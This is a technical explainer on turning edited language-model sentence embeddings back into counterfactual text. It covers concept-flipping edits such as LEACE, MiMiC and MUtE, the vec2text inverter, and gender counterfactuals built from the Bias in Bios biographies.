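# Decoding edited language-model representations into counterfactual text

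## What it means to decode an edited representation

A language model converts each text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes everything else from them. Researchers can do arithmetic on a vector to change one property it encodes, such as the gender of the person the text describes. Decoding turns the edited vector back into a sentence that people can read. Ideally, that sentence matches the original text except for the one property. In practice, it usually differs in other ways too, and it is hard to tell which differences come from the edit and which from the decoding.

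Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, illustrate the procedure with a short biography. It begins "She received her undergraduate degree from Emory University" and then mentions a law degree from the University of Houston Law Center. A model maps this text to a vector, simplified in the illustration to four numbers, (−30, 7, 22, 16), though a real vector has hundreds. A function then moves the vector towards the region where biographies of men lie, which gives (13, −1, −9, 32). Another model uses these numbers to write "He received his undergraduate degree from Houston College of Law", with the law degree now from Emory. The edit changed the gender as intended, but it also swapped the two schools.

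An encoder is a model that maps a text *s* to a vector, enc(*s*). It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector, called a hidden state, per token position at every layer. Avitan and colleagues take the last layer's hidden states from GTR-base, a text-retrieval model, and average them into a single vector for the whole biography, called the sentence embedding. A concept is a labelled property of the text, in this case gender, and the edit *f* is the function that flips it (other edits erase a concept instead). Edits are also called interventions or representation surgery. The output of the edit, *f*(enc(*s*)), is the edited state.

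The model that turns a vector back into text is the inverter, *D*. Put together, the steps give the decoded counterfactual:

$$s' = D(f(\mathrm{enc}(s)))$$

Avitan and colleagues write enc⁻¹ for what this report calls *D*. A separate letter is safer because nobody has an exact inverse of an encoder. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), whose vec2text inverter is used in the example above, treat the task in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* as a search for a text whose embedding is as close as possible to a given vector. For an unedited embedding, the correct answer is the text it came from. An edited representation may not be the embedding of any text, and although the inverter still returns a sentence, there is no original to compare it with.

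We can't tell from the two sentences alone whether the gender edit swapped the schools. Avitan and colleagues warn that their inverter often alters numbers and place names by itself. To separate the two causes, we need a third text, the reconstruction *D*(enc(*s*)), which the same inverter produces without the edit. Any difference between *s* and *s'* beyond the intended flip is an off-target change. The part caused by the inverter, which also occurs without an edit, is inversion error.

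A person could rewrite the biography by hand. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), crowdworkers did this with restaurant reviews, editing each as if one aspect of the meal had been different and all else the same. In a toy example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." The process expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, and five more crowdworkers had to check each edit. For gender, a rule that swaps pronouns and titles takes less work, and *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses texts made by such a rule as the ground truth for decoded ones. One test sentence describes a man with a BA from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a PhD from the University of South Carolina. The rule changes three words, one "He" and two "his". The decoded version changes the same three words, but also moves Mercyhurst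 to South Carolina and invents an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania for the doctorate.

The rule works better on that sentence, but we can't learn anything about the encoder from it, because whoever wrote the rule decided in advance that gender means pronouns and titles. Avitan and colleagues argue that texts often convey gender in subtler ways, and that an encoder picks up cues no one has managed to list.

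### Why decode at all

The edited vector is enough for some purposes. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on vectors, can confirm that the edited state now counts as male. But the probe doesn't show what else changed. In the toy example, all four numbers changed, and nobody could have guessed from them that the schools would swap.

The reason for decoding most specific to this method is to see what an edit changed. For example, Avitan and colleagues print a random sample of biographies that includes one of a Dr. Ahn. In the reconstruction, he holds a certificate from the American Board of Pediatrics. In the text decoded after a male-to-female edit, she holds one from the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". The inverter kept the Board of Pediatrics when there was no edit, so the edit seems to have introduced the nursing certificate, and with it an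 association between women and nursing. One biography proves little, and an inverter may make new kinds of mistakes on vectors unlike those it was trained on, but a gender probe would not have revealed this change at all.

The comparison text matters a great deal. Avitan and colleagues also show the biography of a lawyer, Barry Wax, whose decoded counterpart is a "Ms. Wax" with a list of practice areas, including family law. They print it beside the original, which lists no practice areas, rather than beside a reconstruction, so the family law could just as well be the inverter's filler as a stereotype.

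People also decode edited representations to test models that accept only text. An edited state can be used only with the encoder that produced it and whatever was built on top of that encoder. A classifier that has a different encoder, or that is available only through a company's interface, needs text as input. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out that counterfactual texts also don't depend on the model under test, so a developer can run the same pairs through several candidate models and rank them by how strongly gender affects each one's output.

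The remaining use of decoded text is as training data. Researchers add each biography's decoded counterpart to the training set with the same profession label, hoping that gender will no longer help a classifier predict the profession. Avitan and colleagues report a smaller gap between the genders after doing so. This method requires decoding only if the classifier takes text as input. Saillenfest trained classifiers directly on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 edited counterparts. Training on decoded text also adds any decoding errors to the training set. For example, Dr. Ahn's decoded biography would mention a nurse's certificate but still be labeled as a doctor's.

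Prompting a large language model is a strong alternative to decoding for testing and for producing training data. Gat and colleagues prompt a model to rewrite a text with one concept changed and certain others held fixed, and they find that differences computed from these rewrites explain classifiers very well. They describe manual editing as accurate but expensive, and word-swapping rules as covering too little; prompting falls between the two. Someone who only wants clean gender-flipped biographies should probably try prompting before building an inverter. But prompting can't show what a particular edit did inside a particular encoder, because the prompted model doesn't receive the edited vector.

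### Inversion and continued generation

Everything so far has used inversion, which rewrites an input text, such as a biography, into a new version that replaces it. A second way to decode an edited state needs no inverter, because the edited model generates the text itself. A model such as GPT2-XL writes one token at a time. It uses its hidden state at the latest position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. Editing the hidden states during this process changes the probabilities, so the model writes something different.

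In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give a model the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then work out how the continuation would have read after an edit, such as one that steers towards the other gender. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference can change the rest of the continuation.

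Suppose the prompt, taken from the opening biography, is "She received her undergraduate degree from" and the edit flips gender from female to male. In continued generation, "She" stays because it is part of the prompt, but the edit may change which school the model names next and whether the following sentence begins with "He". An inverter gets only the vector, without the prompt, so it must regenerate the pronoun, the schools and the degrees.

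Inversion is used to find out how the biography would read if it were about a man, while continued generation is used to find out what the model writes next once its internal state has shifted towards men. If the edited model names a different university, that is no evidence that the biography's sentence embedding ties universities to gender. Likewise, a faithful inverted text is weak evidence of how the edited model would behave in use. A reader can check an inverted text against the original word by word, but a continuation has no counterpart in the input, so it has to be compared with a continuation from the unedited model.

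### The effect of a concept

Often the decoded text is only a means, and what one wants in the end is a number: how much does gender matter to this classifier? The concept effect is the average change in a model's output when only the concept in its input text changes. With *m* for the model under test and *C* for the concept, which goes from value *c* to value *c'*, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_m = \mathbb{E}\big[m(s) \mid do(C = c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(s) \mid do(C = c)\big]$$

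*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), by Goyal and colleagues, defines the causal concept effect for image classifiers; in causal inference the same quantity is called the average treatment effect. The symbol *do* means that someone sets the concept to a value and lets everything else come out as it otherwise would, rather than selecting texts that already have that value. Comparing a classifier's average output on existing biographies of women and of men would mix the effect of gender with that of everything that goes along with it, above all the occupations in which women or men are more common.

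Comparing pairs of texts is a way around this. One subtracts the model's output on each original text from its output on the counterfactual, then averages the differences. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an occupation classifier gives "attorney" a probability of 0.80 for the woman in the opening biography and 0.86 for the man in its decoded counterpart. If only gender had changed, the effect for this biography would be 0.06. But the schools changed too, and they may account for some of the difference.

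The formula describes interventions, whereas the pairs represent counterfactuals. An intervention changes the model and then draws a new sample from it, with no connection to any earlier text. A counterfactual is the same text as it would have read had the concept been different, with everything else, including chance, unchanged. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), averaging the counterfactuals from any well-defined method over all individuals should recover the interventional distribution. This justifies estimating the formula from pairs, provided the pairs are sound.

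It is doubtful that a decoded text is a counterfactual in this strict sense. Ravfogel and colleagues reserve the word for strings sampled with the same random draws as the original. Inversion links *s'* to *s* only through the information about the text that the vector contains. The term "decoded counterfactual" is therefore best read as describing the method's goal.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

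The main experiments on decoded counterfactuals use one dataset, the 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls made between 2014 and 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The number of biographies per occupation ranges from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers.

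The occupation label comes from the first sentence, which the researchers then remove, so a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. Their invented example is a registered nurse named Nancy Lee. The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which covers her degree from Lehigh University and her experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

The gender label comes from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a binary label leaves out people who don't fit it. An edit learned from these labels could also satisfy them by changing little besides pronouns. But the biographies contain other traces of gender. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, their occupation classifiers still did better for one gender than for the other in many occupations. So an edit that changes more than the pronouns is not necessarily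 faulty, and some of what looks like damage in a decoded text may be something the encoder associates with gender.

In practice, length limits which biographies can be decoded. They run from 18 to 194 tokens, with a median of 72, which is more than current inverters handle comfortably. Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on 64-token sequences and analysed only the biographies that fit, 7,578 of men and 6,982 of women. Saillenfest used an inverter limited to 32 tokens, which left 628 of roughly 98,000 test texts.

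## Choosing the edit that flips the concept

The gender labels in *Bias in Bios* divide the biographies' embeddings into two clouds of points, one for women and one for men. An edit moves a point out of its cloud, and an edit that flips gender should move it into the other one. The edits researchers use differ mainly in whether they account only for the clouds' centres or also for their width and shape.

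The source class, *c*, is the class a text starts in, and the target class, *c'*, is the class it should end up in. Each class has a mean embedding, $\mu_c$ or $\mu_{c'}$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma_c$ or $\Sigma_{c'}$, which measures how far the embeddings spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Most of the differences between edits show up in one dimension, so in our example an embedding is a single number, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed. The source class has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the target class has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the text we want to flip has embedding 3.

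### Shifting by the difference of means

The simplest edit adds the difference between the class means:

$$f(h) = h + \mu_{c'} - \mu_c$$

The difference here is −2, so 3 becomes 1. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove that, among affine edits that are applied only to the source class and give the two classes the same mean, this shift changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. An affine edit multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

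Equal class means are useful because no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess at the concept. The literature calls this property guardedness. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score may still rank the two groups better than chance, so evaluating a probe by ranking (AUROC) can reveal gender in embeddings whose class means are identical.

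The shift assumes that the classes differ only in their means. In the example they also differ in width, and the edited text at 1 sits where the average source text started. After the shift, 31% of source texts are still above 0, the halfway point between the original means, compared with 16% of genuine target texts. This may partly explain why fewer than half of the gender markers showed the target gender when Saillenfest decoded embeddings edited this way.

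### Why erasure is not a flip

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues' paper *LEACE* (2023), makes the concept unreadable for linear classifiers and otherwise changes the embeddings as little as possible. It uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of both classes taken together:

$$f(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

The formula, read from right to left, centres the embedding and then whitens it by multiplying by $\Sigma^{+1/2}$, the (pseudo-)inverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. After whitening, all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. Multiplying by *P* keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that varies with the label, which lies along a single direction if the concept has two values. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result.

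Singh and colleagues print the LEACE formula with the two powers of $\Sigma$ swapped, and describe $\Sigma^{1/2}$ as the whitening transform. If one takes $\Sigma$ to be the covariance matrix, implementing the formula as printed still makes the class means equal, but it is not the smallest change that does so.

In one dimension, removing the only direction moves every text to the overall mean, 0. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so it keeps nearly all of its content. In both cases, the edited vector ends up between the classes instead of in the target class. Singh and colleagues point out that leaving a model unable to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text doesn't make it write only non-toxic text, and might even make it write more toxic text.

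An inverter has to produce a pronoun even when the vector favours neither "he" nor "she". *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language*, the preprint in which Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) first described their method, includes the biography of a female yoga teacher. The version decoded after LEACE begins with "He" but later mentions an illness "which has given her perspective".

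Erasure can still serve as the first half of a flip. If we know the text's label, a variant called Oracle LEACE subtracts the text's own class mean and adds the overall mean, which takes 3 to 2. Adding the target class's offset from the overall mean, which is −1, then gives 1, the same answer as the mean difference. *MIDSTEER* (2026) also builds a flip on LEACE, LEACE-Switch, and derives the assumptions under which it is the best affine flip.

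### Matching the spread as well as the mean

MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), also from Singh and colleagues, gives the source class both the mean and the covariance of the target class:

$$f(h) = W h + b, \qquad W = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{c'}\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_{c'} - W\mu_c$$

In one dimension, *W* is the ratio of the standard deviations, here 1/2. The text at 3 is one standard deviation above the source mean, and MiMiC moves it to one standard deviation above the target mean, at 0. Now 16% of source texts end up above 0, as in the target class.

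MiMiC is again the smallest affine edit that meets its condition. If both classes are normally distributed, it also makes their distributions identical with the least total movement, so it is the optimal transport map between them. Saillenfest therefore calls it "linear OT". If the classes aren't normal, only the mean and covariance match, and a non-linear classifier may still tell edited texts from real ones. The formula needs covariance matrices of full rank, which are hard to get with hundreds of dimensions and a modest number of texts. Avitan and colleagues use a regularisation term of 10⁻⁵.

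LEACE and MiMiC both sent our text to 0 only because of where it started. A text at 5 would go to 0 under LEACE and to 1 under MiMiC. With more dimensions, the two methods can give the same gender coordinate but quite different vectors. Suppose a second coordinate measures how much of a biography is about research. Its mean is 0 in both classes, its standard deviation is 1 in the source class and 3 in the target class, and it is uncorrelated with the first coordinate. A text at (3, 2) goes to (0, 2) under LEACE and to (0, 6) under MiMiC.

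For a concept with two values, LEACE moves a vector only along the line through the two class means. MiMiC also matches the covariance of the target class, so it can change any coordinate in which the classes differ in spread. In this example, it tripled the research coordinate even though women and men talk about research equally often on average. Matching the covariance therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller off-target change.

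### MiMiC+ and its sign

Avitan and colleagues also wanted a stronger edit, so they took MiMiC's output and pushed it further along the line between the class means:

$$f(h) = f_{\mathrm{MiMiC}}(h) + \alpha v$$

with a strength α of 2. They define *v* as $\mu_c - \mu_{c'}$, the source mean minus the target mean. That vector points from the target class back to the source class. In our example *v* would be +2, and the text would go from 0 to 4, deeper into the source class than where it began. With the sign reversed, $v = \mu_{c'} - \mu_c$, it goes to −4.

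The published version repeats the preprint's definition and its remark that the push goes towards the mean of the source class. The results only make sense with the opposite sign. Avitan and colleagues' annotators read 84 of 100 women's biographies decoded after MiMiC+ as being about men, and 88 of 100 men's biographies as being about women. With the printed sign, most of those texts should have kept their original gender, and probably exaggerated it. So the error is most likely in the formula, not the experiments. Anyone who implements MiMiC+ should use target minus source, and anyone who reuses existing code should check which way its vector points.

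### Reflection, and a detour through a shared space

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) developed AlterRep, which doesn't use class means, for *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They wanted to know whether BERT, a model that fills in masked words, uses information about where a relative clause ends when it chooses between "is" and "are".

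They first train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states. Then they remove the direction it relies on, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat. This gives a set of mutually perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, eight in their experiments, which together span the concept subspace. A hidden state is then the sum of its components along these directions and a remainder $h^N$. If the target class is on the negative side and the directions have length 1, the edit amounts to

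$$f(h) = h^N - \alpha \sum_{i} |w_i^\top h|\, w_i$$

The edit flips the sign of components on the wrong side, keeps the sign of those already on the right side, and scales both by α. With α = 1, a vector on the wrong side of every classifier becomes its mirror image, so our text's component goes from 3 to −3. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which would take it to −12.

AlterRep assumes that a few linear directions encode the concept and that the counterfactual of a text far inside one class belongs equally far inside the other. Its formula has no intercept, so the class boundary must pass through the origin, and embeddings that aren't centred there need centring first. A text close to the boundary barely moves unless α is large, but a large α moves texts farther from the boundary a very long way.

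MUtE (Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure), which Saillenfest published in September 2026, fits one invertible map per class. Each map takes its class into a shared space in which both classes have the same distribution. To flip a text, one goes in by the source class's map and comes out by the inverse of the target class's:

$$f(h) = f_{c'}^{-1}\big(f_c(h)\big)$$

Stopping in the shared space would erase the concept. A text and its counterpart have the same position there.

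Saillenfest builds the maps in rounds. Each round rotates the axes, then adjusts each coordinate separately. It computes the fraction of the class's texts that have a lower value, and replaces the value with the one that has the same fraction below it in a standard normal distribution. Four rounds were enough for the experiment that decoded biographies. In our example, 3 becomes 1 in the shared space and then 0 in the output, as with MiMiC. The two methods would give different results for skewed or lumpy classes, because MUtE aims to match the whole distribution, not just its mean and covariance. But MUtE is slower to apply, and it handles only one concept at a time, which must have discrete values.

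| Edit | Where 3 goes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | The classes differ only by a shift |
| LEACE | 0 | One linear direction holds the concept |
| MiMiC | 0 | Mean and covariance describe each class |
| MiMiC+, α = 2, sign corrected | −4 | As MiMiC, and that overshooting helps |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | −3 | The classes mirror each other across the boundary |
| MUtE | 0 | Invertible maps can make the classes coincide |

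### The right counterpart for one text

MiMiC and MUtE both try to make the edited source texts match the target class as a group, but a match between groups doesn't show that any one text went to the right place. Suppose we reverse MiMiC's map, so that a text one standard deviation above the source mean lands one standard deviation *below* the target mean. Our text now goes to −2 instead of 0. The edited class still has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so no test that compares the two classes could distinguish the maps, even though they place the texts in opposite order.

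With hundreds of dimensions, there are infinitely many such maps. One of them could send a female lawyer's biography to where a male surgeon's belongs and a female surgeon's to where a male lawyer's belongs, and every statistic about the class would be the same.

So each method needs another principle for choosing among the maps. MiMiC chooses the map that moves the embeddings least. Saillenfest relies on the observation that encoders often represent a concept as a fixed direction. The first round of MUtE aligns the means of the two classes, so its flips mostly follow the difference between them, and later rounds adjust from there. Moving the embeddings least and following a fixed direction are both reasonable principles, since a counterfactual is supposed to leave everything else alone. But neither follows from the gender labels, and a short distance between embeddings needn't mean a small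 difference in meaning. Gender might also affect the embedding of a biography full of pronouns more than that of one with a single "she", and then a shift that is right on average would be wrong for both.

Testing individual matching requires pairs of texts, such as a biography and a version of it in which a person or a rule has swapped the gender. One encodes both, edits the first embedding, and measures how close it comes to the second. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) uses this test to compare edited vectors, computed by regression, with ground-truth counterfactuals. Anyone with even a few hundred pairs should probably do the same before training an inverter, because a bad match is much harder to recognise once decoding has added errors.

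### What moves along with gender

All of these edits learn from labelled texts, and they can't separate gender from whatever else differs between women's and men's biographies. The mean difference shows this most clearly. For a male-to-female flip, with *o* for the occupation, we can split it in two:

$$\mu_F - \mu_M = \sum_o P(o \mid F)\,(\mu_{F,o} - \mu_{M,o}) \;+\; \sum_o \big[P(o \mid F) - P(o \mid M)\big]\,\mu_{M,o}$$

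The first sum compares women and men in the same occupation. The second comes from the different mix of occupations among women and men. Even if the encoder gave women and men in the same occupation identical embeddings, the second sum would still push men's biographies towards nursing, because a larger share of the women in the data are nurses.

The decoded texts are consistent with this. Avitan and colleagues list the words whose frequency changes most between reconstructions and decoded counterfactuals. After a male-to-female MiMiC edit, "maternal" and "newborn" become more common and "enterprise" and "hardware" less so. After a female-to-male edit, "developer" becomes more common and "classrooms" less so. They also noticed that the "Dr." in doctors' biographies often turned into "Ms". Because they compare with reconstructions, the inverter's general tendencies shouldn't account for these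 shifts. The lists also contain strings of digits and odd words such as "wallpapers", so I wouldn't read much into any single word.

Choosing the training texts carefully can reduce the problem. Ravfogel and colleagues generated theirs from templates, so that the same word appeared inside a relative clause in one sentence and outside it in another. They also put every verb in the past tense, which kept singular and plural verb forms, which they wanted to measure later, out of the concept subspace. Rewriting hundreds of thousands of biographies this way is impractical, but computing the difference of means within each occupation and averaging the results removes the second sum.

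*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes two erasure methods similar to this idea. One makes the concept unreadable within each class of the task, such as each occupation, instead of across the whole dataset. The other, a linear eraser called SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. Other correlates of gender, such as the medical specialties that women and men choose, would remain after the averaging. Whether they count as errors depends on which effect of the concept one wants to estimate.

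### Settings that affect decoding

A stronger edit flips more markers but moves the vector further from those of real texts. In our example, MiMiC+ with the corrected sign ends up three standard deviations beyond the target mean, where an inverter would have seen almost no training examples. When Avitan and colleagues edited the biography of the lawyer Barry Wax with MiMiC, family law was only one of the practice areas that appeared in the decoded text. With MiMiC+, the decoded lawyer works in "all areas of family law", including child custody and "spousal care". The original text and the inverter are the same in both cases, so the stronger push is the likely cause. It seems sensible to start without the extra push and increase α only if the decoded pronouns don't flip.

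With inversion, the inverter mostly determines which layer to edit, because the edit has to produce the kind of vector it takes as input. Continued generation allows a choice of layer, but a probe is a poor guide to which one to edit. Ravfogel and colleagues found information about relative clauses in every layer of BERT, but only edits to the middle layers changed its verb predictions in a way consistent with English grammar.

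One can also edit before or after pooling, which averages hidden states into a sentence embedding. An affine edit gives the same result either way, but AlterRep and MUtE don't, because their changes depend on which side of a boundary, or where in the class, each vector lies. Even an affine edit needs means and covariances estimated from the kind of vector it will change. Averages over sixty tokens vary much less than single hidden states, so a MiMiC matrix fitted on one kind would stretch the other by the wrong amount.

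The last choice is where to get the concept label. The mean-difference edit and MiMiC apply only to texts of the source class, so they require knowing or guessing each text's class first. If the mean-difference edit is mistakenly applied to a text already in the target class, it moves that text from −1 to −3. LEACE needs no label once fitted, and AlterRep uses its own classifiers to determine which side each text is on.

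MUtE can use either the true class or a predicted one, and a wrong prediction moves the text in the wrong direction. For example, a classifier would easily mistake a source text at −1 for a target text, and the text would then move to 1 instead of −2. Saillenfest saw such reversals in synthetic data, but they did little harm on real biographies. When he added edited embeddings to the training data of occupation classifiers, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.171 to 0.099 with true labels and to 0.105 with predicted ones. But gender is easy to predict from a biography full of pronouns, and a concept that is harder to predict would produce more reversals.

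## Decoding an edited sentence embedding with a trained inverter

After the edit, we have a vector and need a sentence. Trying every possible sentence is infeasible, so vec2text, the inverter from the opening example, guesses a text, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess. Morris and colleagues built vec2text to show that leaked embeddings reveal private text, so they could assume that every vector came from a real text. That assumption is false for most edited vectors, and vec2text cannot detect when it is false.

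### How vec2text searches for a text

For a target vector $e$, vec2text looks for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\mathrm{enc}(x), e)$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The inverter uses two models, which both start as T5-base, a general text-to-text model.

The first-guess model generates a text from the embedding alone. T5 takes one vector per token as input, so a small network expands the single embedding into 16 vectors that take the place of token vectors. Morris and colleagues trained the model on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens and paired with its GTR-base embedding.

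The corrector has more to work with. Its inputs are the target vector, the current guess, the guess's own vector and the difference between the two vectors. To train it, Morris and colleagues ran the first-guess model on the training passages, encoded the guesses, and taught the corrector to write the true passage. The corrector therefore learned to make a single correction, from a first guess straight to the answer, but at test time it works repeatedly on its own output. The whole procedure is short:

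1. Generate a first guess *x* from *e*.
2. Encode the guess to get enc(*x*).
3. Give the corrector *e*, enc(*x*), *e* − enc(*x*) and *x*, and let it write a new guess.
4. Encode the new guess. If it is closer to *e* than the old one, keep it and return to step 3.
5. Stop when the guess is close enough to *e*, when it no longer gets closer, or when the budget of steps runs out.

Published versions differ in how they stop. Morris and colleagues run up to 50 steps, and with beam search they accept a new text only if it is closer to the target than the last one. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) allows five steps and stops early if similarity no longer improves.

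Beam search keeps several guesses at once. With a beam width of *b*, the corrector generates *b* new versions of each of the *b* current guesses, and the search keeps the *b* distinct texts whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Morris and colleagues trace the procedure on a sentence about Nabo Gass, "a German painter and glass artist" born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. The first guess has the right name and country, but calls him only "an artist", born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its similarity to the target is 0.85. The corrector takes this guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and produces text describing Gass as a German painter and glass artist, born on 18 August 1954 in "Egeland". The similarity rises to 0.99. vec2text encodes the new text, computes a much smaller difference and runs the corrector again. This second correction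 fixes the day and the town, and a third adds a missing comma.

The similarity rounds to 0.99 both before and after the second correction, so the wrong birthday and the made-up town together change it by less than 0.01. Biographies consist largely of such details, and vec2text can recover them only if the target vector is that accurate.

Encoding each new guess is essential. Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector without this feedback, and after 50 rounds it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the corrector with feedback. The first guess matters much less. When they replaced it with random tokens, vec2text still recovered 50.0% of texts after 20 steps, compared with 51.6% normally. If the same holds for edited vectors, a first guess with the right pronoun does little to ensure that the final text keeps it, because the later steps largely determine the result.

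### Reconstruction scores

BLEU, the usual score, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the 2023 results of Morris and colleagues for 32-token Wikipedia passages and GTR-base embeddings. It also shows the results Seputis, Li and colleagues got when they reran the released models for *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

| Search | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 rerun | Exact, 2023 | Exact, 2025 rerun |
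|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 step | 50.7 | 49.4 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20 steps | 83.9 | 83.6 | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 steps | 85.4 | 84.6 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 steps with beam search | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The often-quoted 92% applies to short passages from the same source as the training data. Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter for longer texts, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. On passages averaging 81 tokens, with 50 steps and beam search, it reached a BLEU score of 55.0 and recovered 8.0% of the passages exactly.

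Morris and colleagues report BLEU scores of 59.6 on MS MARCO (web passages) and 44.9 on Climate-FEVER (a fact-checking collection), two other collections with texts about as long as the median biography. For texts of around 128 tokens, most scores were between 14 and 26. An inverter not trained on biographies would probably get a good part of each biography wrong even from an unedited embedding.

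Vec2text recovers names better than one might expect from these scores. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. When it gets a name wrong, the result can still look plausible. In one note, it changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson".

### Length, domain and noise

Seputis and colleagues found that both released inverters work best on texts of the same length as their training texts. The OpenAI inverter, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, reached a BLEU of only 43.4 on 32-token passages, even with beam search. Morris and colleagues had reported 83.4 for such passages, but with a separate 32-token model that they never released.

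More steps didn't help. Without beam search, BLEU was 40.8 after one correction and 37.8 after twenty, and the similarity stayed at 0.91. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for why this inverter does so badly on short texts, but their result shows that the loop can stall even on a genuine embedding.

They also got lower scores than the original paper on most of the collections that were unlike the training data. On the biomedical collection BioASQ, they got a BLEU score of 8.6, while the original paper reported 22.8. Their results for MS MARCO closely matched the original ones. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used different versions of the model, and note that some of the original test samples had as few as 90 texts. The 2023 scores on unfamiliar text are probably optimistic.

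Elaasar and Lopes used only texts of 60 to 80 characters, to roughly separate the effect of the kind of text from that of its length. They trained new inverters for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested each on five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each. They ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when checking whether the output matched the original.

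| Kind of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The low numbers for GTR-base don't contradict the 2023 results. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five steps and no beam search, and they trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, far longer than the test texts. Each encoder had only one training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

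Many of the health-related instructions follow set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this may explain the high scores, but they didn't test how much an inverter could predict without any embedding. The same question arises for biographies, which also use many set phrases. An inverter that has learned the usual wording of biographies can write "is board certified by" with very little information from the vector, and a reader can't tell which words came from the vector and which from that learned wording.

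The remaining weakness is sensitivity to noise. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of GTR-base embeddings and ran ten correction steps. BLEU was 80.4 without noise, 72.3 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 10.3 with 0.01. (The noise level for the smaller drop is listed as 0.1 in their text but 0.001 in their table.) Noise of 0.01 reduced the quality of document retrieval by only about 2%. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the trend, and found that rounding the embeddings to 8 bits lowered BLEU on one collection from 59.1 to 19.0 while retrieval quality stayed the same.

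A pipeline should therefore store embeddings at full precision. More importantly here, an inverter can fail on changes to a vector that barely affect its other uses.

### A recipe for biographies

In *Intervention Lens*, an earlier version of their paper on string counterfactuals, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted vec2text. They trained the first-guess model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on 64-token passages from Natural Questions, the Wikipedia-based collection that Morris and colleagues had used, and then for 20 more epochs on biographies. They trained the corrector for 10 epochs on biographies. They decoded with 20 correction steps and a beam width of 4.

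The 64-token length is a compromise. An inverter works best at the length it was trained on, and almost no biographies fit into 32 tokens. But a 64-token text has about twice as many details to recover from the same 768 numbers as a 32-token text, so using even longer texts would make each reconstruction worse.

Natural Questions provides a wide range of names, places and subjects, and fine-tuning on biographies then avoids the drop in quality on unfamiliar text. A less obvious drawback of fine-tuning is that the inverter learns which details usually accompany "she" and which accompany "he". When the vector does not specify a detail, the inverter will tend to supply one that was common in training.

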